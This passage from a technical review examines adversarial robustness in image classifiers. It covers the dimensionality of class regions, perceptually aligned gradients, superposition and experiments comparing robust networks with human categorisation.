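If three axes have a variance of 1 each, the ratio is $3^2/3 = 3$. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, the ratio is $6^2/18 = 2$, because one axis has most of the variance. Axes with small variances add little to the ratio, even when there are many of them. For example, one axis with a variance of 100 plus 3,000 axes with variances of 0.01 gives a ratio of only 1.7. A low ratio for photographs therefore means that a few directions, such as overall brightness and coarse layout, hold most of the variation. The photographs can still contain fine detail.

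A second measure, two nearest neighbours, estimates dimension from the distances between each sample and its two closest neighbours. In a space with many dimensions, the second neighbour is usually barely farther away than the first. For large regions this measure gives only a lower bound, since an accurate estimate would need far too many samples.

| Images | Colour values | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
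|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | 3,072 | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, one class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks, class average | 3,072 | about 250 | about 150 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | 150,528 | about 20 | not measured |
| Standard ImageNet network (ResNet-50), one class | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not measured |
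| CLIP, prompts for scenes such as a bedroom | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. It also varied widely between classes within a network. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. ImageNet networks showed the same trend at a confidence threshold of 0.8.

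Nearly all the samples looked like static to Salvatore and colleagues, even for quite robust networks. The exceptions came from the smallest regions of the most robust networks. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples were recognisable for horses, dogs and deer, whose regions had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. In another with 60% robust accuracy, recognisable dogs and horses came from regions with ratios of about 300. On ImageNet, samples from lower-dimensional regions tended to show recognisable textures and parts of objects rather than whole objects.

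The samples from robust networks also had more coarse structure than static, but less than photographs. The samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

CLIP is a network trained to match images with captions, so Salvatore and colleagues replaced class confidence with a similarity score between an image and a prompt. Regions for prompts describing real scenes had about the same dimension as the region for a string of random letters. But the regions included only images with a similarity of at least 0.6, and photographs typically reach only about 0.3 with a simple prompt such as "an image of a cat". The regions therefore contain few ordinary photographs, if any, and their size shows how many strange images score that high rather than how CLIP separates one kind of photograph from another.

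### Why a high-dimensional region comes close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples exist because each class region extends in almost every direction and so passes close to every image. They illustrate this with a filled ellipsoid that has $d$ dimensions and a random centre in a space of $D$ dimensions. A random image differs from the centre along every axis. Along the $D - d$ axes in which the ellipsoid has no width, the image has to cover the whole difference to reach it. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so these axes contribute $(D-d)/6$ to the squared distance. Along the other axes, the image only has to reach the ellipsoid's surface. The total is roughly

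$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

The radii were chosen to give the full-dimensional ellipsoid about the same volume as a standard CIFAR-10 region. With these radii, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere. In the trained networks, the squared distance from random static to the sample the search reached similarly fell from about 600 for the regions with the lowest dimension to close to zero for those with the highest. Starting the search from photographs gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks in much the same way.

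The ellipsoid explains less than it seems to. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 has a length of at most 1.74. A region with all the dimensions can therefore still be out of reach of an ordinary attack. The formula also gives nearly the same squared distance for 250 dimensions (about 470) as for 10 (about 510). If it described real networks, reducing the most robust networks' regions to the dimension of photographs would move them only about 4% farther away.

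### Whether dimension explains robustness

A classifier can be robust even if its class regions are high-dimensional, although Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't be robust unless their regions become as low-dimensional as the human ones. Suppose a classifier labels an image "bright" when the average of its colour values exceeds 0.51. Random static has an average close to 0.5, so only about 3% of static images are bright, but raising every colour value by 0.01 makes a typical one bright. The bright region is therefore close to almost all static, and its samples have a participation ratio near 3,072. For a photograph with an average of 0.3 to become bright, however, its colour values would have to rise by an average of 0.21, or about 54/255. The classifier would therefore be very robust on a dataset of clearly dark and clearly bright photographs, despite its enormous bright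 region.

The example also shows that high dimension doesn't imply large volume. No input can have a confidence above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten regions of a CIFAR-10 network never overlap and can't each fill most of the space. In the strict sense, the regions of robust networks also have 3,072 dimensions, because a network's confidence changes continuously and every input above the threshold is therefore surrounded by a small ball of inputs that are also above it. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on how the search produces them.

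For standard networks, the static that the search starts from probably accounts for most of the result. The search stops as soon as confidence passes 0.9, which in these networks happens after it has hardly moved, so the samples are almost unchanged static. Static has a participation ratio of $D$, and an estimate from $N$ samples gives roughly $D/(1 + D/N)$. With a million samples, the number in Salvatore and colleagues' convergence tests, this is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and 131,000 for ImageNet. Both are very close to the values reported for standard networks. If the same search started from photographs, its samples would be almost unchanged photographs, and the participation ratio should be near 10 for the same network and the same class.

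The measured link between dimension and distance is therefore not independent evidence for the theory. A short search leaves the samples close to static, which makes their dimension high, so the two measurements should be correlated whatever the region's shape. The experiments do show that standard networks will confidently assign static to any class after a tiny change, while the most robust networks require a much larger one. But this result, like those from photographs in the previous section, is about distance.

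For robust networks, the search may miss most of the region. Gradient ascent tends to find inputs that are easy to reach from static, and these could be a narrow sample of the inputs the network assigns to the class. The procedure also varied between networks, since the more robust ones sometimes needed added noise or momentum for the search to succeed. The search failed for two combinations of network and class, one with dogs and one with horses. In other robust networks these classes had some of the smallest regions, so the missing values could have been among the lowest.

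The fixed threshold is also a problem because robust networks are less confident. Their confidence on correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images is typically 60% to 70%, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. A typical photograph of a horse therefore lies inside a standard network's horse region but outside a robust network's. Scaling the scores also changes the measurement, as it does for thickness. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 requires a score difference of 2.2, so after all the scores are halved, an input qualifies only if its original difference was at least 4.4. The search then has to go farther, and the samples will probably look less like static. This effect could explain some of the trend across the 18 networks. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of test photographs passes.

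The 18 networks also differ in architecture, training data and training method, so the correlation across them can't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could test the effect of curvature separately with their penalty, CURE, but nobody appears to have done the equivalent for dimension. If a penalty on the spread of a class region raised robust accuracy, Salvatore and colleagues' explanation would have much stronger support.

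The recognisable horses, dogs and deer are harder to explain by the sampling method, because random static contains no such shapes. They must come from what the robust networks learned about these classes. However, Salvatore and colleagues judged the samples by eye. Even in their most robust networks, most classes gave images that no person would put in the class.

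## Gradients and internal features of robust classifiers

The few recognisable horses and dogs that Salvatore and colleagues produced from static fit a pattern that other researchers had noticed in 2018. If one keeps changing an image to raise a robust network's score for another class, the image often starts to look like that class. With a standard network, the same procedure only makes the image grainy. This finding has probably done the most to encourage the belief that robust training finds the true classes, because a network that had learned nothing about dogs could hardly be used to turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. But the finding is about gradients, which do not by themselves determine where a boundary lies.

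### What a gradient shows about the boundary

The gradient of $F = f_i - f_j$ measures how fast the score for class $i$ rises relative to the score for class $j$ as each colour value increases. $F$ is zero along the boundary between the two classes, so its gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary. At an image away from the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface where $F$ has the same value as at the image, and this surface may not be parallel to the boundary. The two gradients point in nearly the same direction if $F$ is nearly linear between the image and the boundary point. Robust networks are closer to linear than standard ones, so their gradient at an image is probably a better guide to the boundary.

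Pictures of gradients usually show the gradient of the loss. For an image with label $y$ and the usual cross-entropy loss, this is

$$\nabla L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j\, \nabla (f_j - f_y),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability the network gives to class $j$. The picture is thus a mixture of score differences, dominated by the classes with the highest probabilities after $y$.

None of this determines where the boundary is. Suppose a network's boundary between cats and dogs is exactly right. Adding 3 to the dog score of every input leaves the gradients of all score differences unchanged, but the dog region grows to include some of the cats. Conversely, adding the same function $h(x)$ to every score changes each score's gradient by $\nabla h$ without changing any labels. The gradient of one score can therefore be almost anything without the boundary moving.

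### Gradients that look like objects

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, plotted the loss gradient for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients before plotting them. The gradients looked like noise for standard networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. Researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned, and also use the term for the related finding that following the gradient produces recognisable images.

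To show this second effect, Tsipras and colleagues ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training. The altered images often looked like another class if the network was robust, and like noisy copies of the original if it was not. Blending the original with the altered image gave a smooth, plausible transition between the classes. They judged these results by eye and described the experiments as exploratory.

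Their explanation is that robust training makes a network ignore changes that people also ignore, so its answers depend on changes that people can see. A linear classifier is a simple example because its gradient is its weights. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell 5s from 7s, standard training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the digit. Adversarial training gave those pixels none, so its weights make a cleaner picture. But adversarial training selected pixels by how well they predict the label in the dataset, so it would also keep a background that strongly predicts the label.

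In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) turned images of horses into images of zebras by raising the zebra score of a robust network trained on only those two classes. This worked with $\ell_2$ training, but they report that $\ell_\infty$-robust classifiers had learned too little about the animals themselves, which can happen when a network relies on backgrounds.

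They also generated images from scratch. For each class, they fitted a multivariate normal distribution to the training images, drew a blurry starting image from it, and used PGD to raise the class score within an $\ell_2$ limit. The results look much better than most of the samples that Salvatore and colleagues generated from noise, perhaps because the starting image already has the typical colours and layout of its class.

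The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. On ImageNet, the generated images scored 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain the difference between the two results by the fact that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one that computes the Inception Score.

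The network used to make these ImageNet pictures classified only 45% of photographs correctly. It could add convincing dog-like features to an image, but it still put most photographs on the wrong side of some decision boundary.

Aligned gradients also occur without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found them in an ImageNet network with randomized smoothing. To generate images of a target class, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image at each step and allowed a total $\ell_2$ change of 40. The results resembled the target class but often lacked overall coherence. A generated solar dish, for instance, consisted of several overlapping dishes. More smoothing noise tended to produce one whole object, while less noise tended to produce parts of objects scattered across the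 picture.

A change of 40 is about twice the size of the one that replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in Tramèr and colleagues' example. The recognisable image at the end of such a path lies deep inside the target region, and the network's label usually changes much earlier. For example, if the path from a cat to a dog is 10 units long, the network's label might change after 1 unit, while people start to see a dog only after 6. The path leads in the right direction, but the boundary is 5 units from where people would put it. Something like this seems to happen on CIFAR-10, where Paiton and colleagues could change a robust network's label with an $\ell_2$ perturbation shorter than 1 for 60% of the images. Testing the boundary itself would require showing people the image at the point where the label changes.

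The gradients are still useful. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and a classifier's gradient can steer them towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports better images when that classifier is robust.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold. They add a small amount of random noise $u$ to an image and split it into a part $u_{\text{on}}$ that runs along the manifold and a part $u_{\text{off}}$ at right angles to it. A network is robust off the manifold, relative to its overall robustness, if the ratio

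$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]}$$

is small. For small noise, $f(x+u) - f(x)$ is about $\nabla f \cdot u$, and its average square is the noise variance times $\|\nabla f\|^2$. The same holds for $u_{\text{off}}$ and the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. So $\rho$ is just the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold, and a network with a small $\rho$ has gradients that lie nearly along it.

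For the tilted boundary in the plane, where the data vary only in $x_1$, this share is $\sin^2\theta$, which is 0.99 at a tilt of 84 degrees, 0.75 at 60 degrees and zero for an upright boundary. In this example, robustness off the manifold, an aligned gradient and an untilted boundary are the same property. This equivalence is nearly a restatement, so the explanation depends on two further claims, one about the Bayes classifier and one about robust training.

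The argument about the Bayes classifier starts from

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j).$$

Each gradient on the right is the direction in which the image becomes more typical of one class. If these directions all run along the data manifold, so does their combination. If the background of an image is independent of its class, the background parts of these gradients are the same for every class and cancel, so the Bayes classifier's gradient is nonzero only in the parts of the image that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues call the corresponding part of the data the signal manifold, and hypothesise that gradients look meaningful to people if and only if they lie on it.

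However, the data do not determine a Bayes classifier off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues define one there by assuming that images have some noise around the manifold, and the result depends on that noise. If one class scatters much more widely around the manifold than another, as in Richardson and Weiss's asymmetric datasets, the Bayes classifier's gradient can point almost entirely off the manifold. The cancellation also requires a background that is independent of the class, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that varied datasets with many classes may not have one. When the background does predict the class, the Bayes classifier uses it, so its gradient highlights the background as well as the object.

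For robust training, they offer a plausible argument but no proof. A penalty on the size of the gradient is the sum of a penalty on its on-manifold part and one on its off-manifold part. The on-manifold part separates the classes, so shrinking it reduces accuracy. Shrinking the off-manifold part doesn't reduce accuracy on the training data, so training should shrink it first.

### Three regimes of robustness

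To test this, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with penalties of increasing strength, using gradient penalties, smoothing noise and $\ell_2$ adversarial training among other methods. They estimated the directions along the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers (here 128) and reconstructs it. Then they compared how much the output changed under random perturbations of equal length on and off the manifold. The different training methods gave the same sequence:

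| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher than on the manifold, but falling | Roughly constant | High |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower than on the manifold | Roughly constant | High |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falling steeply |

This supports the claim that training reduces off-manifold sensitivity first. But entering the middle regime is a weak standard. With 128 of 3,072 dimensions on the manifold, a random gradient would have about 4% of its squared length on the manifold, and a network with that gradient would be equally sensitive to small perturbations on and off the manifold. A network therefore enters the middle regime as soon as its gradient is better aligned with the manifold than a random one. If 10% of the squared length lay on the manifold, the network would be about 1.6 times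 as sensitive on it as off it, even though the other 90% would lie off the manifold.

Srinivas and colleagues also measured how meaningful the gradients look. They used a diffusion model to estimate the direction that makes an image more probable, then compared it with the network's gradient using LPIPS, which measures visual similarity from the activations of another image network. The similarity rose with robustness, peaked in the middle regime and fell in the excessive one. It also rose with robustness on ImageNet. On a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, it fell again for excessively robust networks.

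This comparison is too weak to justify the name "Bayes-aligned". In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the researchers summed the gradients of all ten class scores and compared the sum with a diffusion model that had no class information. Adding the same function to all the scores would change this sum without changing any label, so the sum carries no information about the decision boundary. They found no qualitative difference when they used the predicted class's gradient and a diffusion model with class information, but a single score's gradient can also contain a large part that is common to all classes. The experiment is good evidence that moderately robust networks have gradients with the visual structure of photographs. Comparing the difference between two class scores with the corresponding difference from a diffusion model would be a better test of the boundary.

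A smaller experiment avoids this problem because the researchers added the irrelevant part of the image themselves. They placed a letter "A", which had no bearing on the class, above or below each MNIST digit. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the adversarially trained network.

### Aligned gradients with little robustness

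Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, showed that a network can have aligned gradients without being very robust, so aligned gradients are not a reliable check on robustness. They trained networks adversarially with $\ell_\infty$ budgets as small as 1/255. The network trained at 1/255 was barely robust at 8/255, but its gradients still followed the objects in the image, and large perturbations turned cats into dogs and trucks into cars.

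They also tested whether the boundaries carry over to another dataset, by training networks on SVHN's photographs of house numbers and having them classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks:

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD at 8/255 | Trained on SVHN, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
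| None | 90.88% | 0.00% | 94.72% | 53.98% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 4.53% | 95.40% | 75.99% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 14.41% | 94.73% | 75.73% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 27.30% | 93.31% | 77.26% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 47.37% | 90.02% | 69.25% |

The last column may be the most relevant to the true classes. People put a handwritten 4 and a 4 on a house in the same class, and training with a small budget moved the boundary so that the network recognised many more of the handwritten digits. A larger budget lost some of that gain. Training on MNIST and testing on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, gave a similar pattern. Accuracy was 75.1% for the standard network, 82.4% at a budget of 0.1 and 74.0% at 0.3. By this test, the best budget is far smaller than the one that gives the highest robust accuracy.

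Networks trained on SVHN with small amounts of random noise, instead of adversarial training, also improved, reaching 72% to 75% accuracy on MNIST. Most of the gain may therefore come from ignoring fine detail that differs between the datasets.

A small budget also worked better than a large one for locating birds in photographs. Aggarwal and colleagues drew a box around the part of each photograph that contributed most to the network's answer, and counted a success if the box overlapped enough with the bird's true position. The success rate was 60% for a standard network, 78% for the network trained with the smallest budget tested and 70% for the one trained with a budget four times as large. *MAGIC* (2022) also uses a classifier trained with a small budget, in its case to edit images, because such a classifier keeps most of its accuracy.

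### Training for aligned gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, reversed the usual experiment and trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any perturbed images. Their loss is

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda \sum_{t} \big(1 - \cos(\nabla f_t(x),\, g_t(x))\big),$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy loss and $g_t(x)$ is a target gradient for class $t$. They tried several targets. The simplest points from the image $x$ to one arbitrary training image of class $t$, and others point to the class average or the nearest image of the class. The most principled target comes from a diffusion model. It is the direction that makes the image more typical of class $t$, minus the direction that makes it more probable in general, which by Bayes' rule estimates $\nabla \log p(t \mid x)$. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave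 these results under AutoAttack:

| Training | Unaltered | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradients towards one image per class | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
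| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

With a vision transformer trained from scratch, the diffusion targets gave 61.0% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 43.0% for $\ell_2$ adversarial training. They also did better on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, and on ResNet-18 at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, twice the budget used in adversarial training. Increasing $\lambda$ raised robust accuracy and produced images that looked more like the target class.

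These results show that shaping the gradients can move the boundary a long way from the data. It is less clear that the gradients have to be meaningful, because pointing them towards one arbitrary photograph per class achieved most of the effect. Suppose a network matched those targets perfectly, including their lengths up to a common factor $c$. Then $\nabla f_t = c(r_t - x)$, where $r_t$ is the chosen photograph, and the difference between two scores has the gradient

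$$\nabla(f_i - f_j) = c(r_i - r_j),$$

which is the same at every $x$. The boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ would be perfectly flat, and would lie wherever the training labels pushed it. The loss therefore discourages curvature, as the CURE penalty does, and this alone could explain much of the robustness. The extra gain from the diffusion targets suggests that information about the classes helps as well.

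### Single units and superposition

If robust training gives networks gradients that people can interpret, it might also make their individual units interpretable. Santurkar and colleagues built a painting tool on this idea. The user marks part of an image, and gradient ascent changes that part to raise the activation of one unit in the network's internal representation. Activating some units adds grass, while activating others adds sky or stripes. The examples are striking, but they are selected. For a convincing test, people would have to name what each unit responds to without knowing whether it came from a standard or a robust network.

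A theory from research on the internal workings of networks gives a reason to expect a difference. Superposition means that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in the layer's activations. The directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ then cannot all be at right angles. If feature $i$ is present with strength $a_i$ and the directions have length one, reading off feature $j$ gives

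$$v_j \cdot \sum_i a_i v_i = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\, (v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The last sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are present in any one image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with the target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading of the target by 0.5. Units in such a layer typically respond to several unrelated features, which makes them hard to interpret.

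*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) connects this to the decision boundary. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the true class is the one with the most evidence. A linear network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes.

For example, a network can represent four classes in two dimensions by giving classes 1 and 3 opposite directions, and classes 2 and 4 opposite directions at right angles to those. If it scores each class along its own direction, the score of class 1 is $a_1 - a_3$ and that of class 2 is $a_2 - a_4$, where $a_i$ is the evidence for class $i$. An input with evidence (0.6, 0.5, 0, 0) is correctly labelled class 1. Raising the evidence for class 3 to 0.15 lowers the score of class 1 to 0.45, so the network chooses class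 2, although class 1 still has the most evidence. The network's boundary between classes 1 and 2 is $a_1 - a_3 = a_2 - a_4$, which is tilted 45 degrees from the true boundary, $a_1 = a_2$. Opposite classes rarely occur together in sparse data, so the tilt causes few errors on ordinary inputs.

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network placed the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Any perturbation that changed the network's label also changed the true class. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretical optimum. This agreement is expected in a linear network because PGD follows almost the same direction at every step.

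Superposition does not always cause errors. With three classes at 120 degrees in a plane, each score is $1.5a_c$ minus half the total evidence. The subtracted amount is the same for every class, so the right class always has the largest score. Interference moves the boundary only if it affects the competing classes unequally. This fits Stevinson and colleagues' view that the arrangement of features, not just their number, determines which attacks work.

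In image classifiers the effect is less clear. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of vision transformers. They used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would change the scores of the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. The high value is partly a result of the setup, because with two dimensions only two numbers determine all ten scores. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the representation's effective dimension from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

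An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has hundreds of dimensions in its last layer for only ten classes and is still vulnerable to attack, so interference between class directions in that layer cannot be the main cause of its vulnerability. Features in earlier layers may still interfere with each other. An ImageNet ResNet-18 is more likely to use superposition even in its last layer, because it computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

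### Whether robust training reduces superposition

Elhage and colleagues found in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed more features into each dimension (superposition), though they hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested whether making networks robust reduces superposition, using networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units. After adversarial training, the networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they examined most closely, the robust network had about half the average interference between features. Robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, which again suggests that the arrangement of features matters. These networks reconstruct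 their inputs and have no classes, so the results apply to decision boundaries only by analogy.

For real classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They trained the autoencoders on activations from ImageNet ResNet-18 networks with $\ell_2$ training budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign that more robust networks have less superposition, since tightly packed features should be harder to separate, and say they know of no other explanation.

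Robust training may reduce the variety of a layer's activations, for example by discarding fine detail, and activations that vary in fewer directions are easier to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlap. This matters because, in the experiment with weight decay, a lower effective dimension went with more interference between the classes. Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD raised the number of active directions in the last stage of the network from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks exploit interference. But adversarial images are also unlike the images that autoencoders normally learn from, and that difference alone could activate extra directions.

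Class directions allow a more direct test because they are the weights of a network's last layer and can be read without an autoencoder. One could compare how much the 1,000 class directions overlap in standard and robust versions of the same ImageNet network. Stevinson and colleagues leave to future work how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

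## Comparisons with human categorisation

Most of the evidence for aligned gradients comes from researchers inspecting images they generated themselves. Asking other people to classify the images is a stronger test, and it treats human categorisation as the standard for the true classes. Ordinary photographs are little use for this, because any accurate network labels most of them as people do, wherever its decision boundary lies. The experiments therefore use artificial images on which a network with the wrong boundary would probably disagree with people.

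### Images that two networks classify differently

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced images that two networks confidently put in different classes. Whatever people answer, they contradict at least one of the networks, so nobody has to decide the true class beforehand. To make an image that network A calls a cat and network B calls a horse, Golan and colleagues maximised the score

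$$c(x) = \min\{p_A(\text{cat}),\; 1 - p_A(\text{horse}),\; p_B(\text{horse}),\; 1 - p_B(\text{cat})\}.$$

Each network gives a separate probability for every class, so it can detect several classes in an image or none. If A gives "cat" 0.9 and "horse" 0.2, while B gives "horse" 0.8 and "cat" 0.1, the score is 0.8. The search starts from random static and follows the gradient of the score. It counts as a success if the score reaches at least 0.75. The search must fail if the two networks have the same regions for both classes.

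People rated how likely each class was to be present in each image. For MNIST, 30 people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. For CIFAR-10, two groups of 30 people each rated 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones. A classifier's score was the correlation between its probabilities and each person's ratings, averaged over people.

No classifier can reach a correlation of 1 with people's ratings, because people disagree. The human noise ceiling is the best result possible given that disagreement. Golan and colleagues estimated a lower bound on it by predicting each person's ratings from the average of everyone else's. The upper bound is the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could achieve.

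When both networks had standard training, people usually saw nothing recognisable in the images. When one network was adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget, the MNIST images showed traces of digits, and people tended to agree with the robust network about which digit it was. Across all the CIFAR-10 images, the two adversarially trained networks predicted people's ratings better than the three networks with standard training. On MNIST, the $\ell_2$-trained network was among the better predictors, but the $\ell_\infty$-trained one was not. Every classifier fell short of the noise ceiling. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images alone, a standard network pretrained on ImageNet predicted the ratings best.

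The way these images are made favours robust networks. An invisible change is enough to alter a standard network's classification, so the search doesn't have to add anything people can see. To alter a robust network's classification, the search has to make a larger change, which people may recognise. The finished image therefore tends to show the class that the robust network assigns, even if that network's boundary is some way from the human one. In addition, the CIFAR-10 networks differed in architecture as well as training.

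### Images that a network cannot tell from a photograph

A model metamer is an image that differs from a photograph but produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made metamers by starting from random static and changing the pixels until the activations matched. Later stages depend only on the matched one, so their activations match too, and the network gives both images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing is right about 6% of the time.

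A metamer of a photograph lies in the network's decision region for the photograph's class. If people can't recognise the metamer, the region includes inputs that people would leave out. The test can't detect a region that is too small. For example, if a network's dog region were only a tiny ball around each training photograph of a dog, the network would do well on metamers of those photographs, because they would all look like dogs, but it would reject nearly every other dog.

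The late-stage metamers of ten networks with standard training often resembled noise, and people's accuracy in recognising them fell close to chance. Feather and colleagues then tested five adversarially trained networks with ResNet-50 and AlexNet architectures. People recognised the metamers of all five significantly more often than those of the standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not give the same benefit. Forcing a standard AlexNet's metamers to be smooth helped less than adversarial training did, so removing grain does not fully explain the improvement.

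These comparisons are among the best controlled in this literature, because the networks share an architecture and comparison with the noise-trained ones separates the effect of adversarial perturbations from that of perturbations in general. Although recognition improved, late-stage metamers of robust networks were still harder to recognise than photographs.

People did not reliably find the metamers of more robust networks easier to recognise. Across 26 visual networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but most of it came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified AlexNets that were about equally robust. One filtered out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, and the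 other began with a stage modelled on the primate visual cortex. People recognised the first network's metamers more often. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognisable.

Starting from static probably matters here, as it did for Salvatore and colleagues' samples of confident regions. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) compared metamers with images found by a gradient-free search for inputs that leave a network's response unchanged. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised these images far more often than they recognised metamers, although the images were much farther from the original photographs. The observers were networks rather than people, but metamers made from static still seem likely to overstate how strange a typical member of a standard network's region looks.

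### Altered photographs that change people's answers

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether image changes that alter a robust network's label also alter the label people choose. They changed photographs from Restricted ImageNet, whose nine classes are kinds of animal such as dogs, birds and crabs. To compute the changes, they used PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, one with standard training and three adversarially trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The 119 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine classes.

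Gaziv and colleagues concentrated on changes with an $\ell_2$ length of up to 30. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 30 shifts each colour value by about 20/255. Random noise of this size does not affect people's answers, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. However, a length of 30 is ten times that of the largest change used to train the network that gave the clearest results.

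With changes of length 30 from that network, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. Changes from the standard network had almost no effect on people. Gaziv and colleagues also directed the changes towards a particular class, such as turning a dog into a crab. People chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph of the intended class, within the same limit on length, had no such effect.

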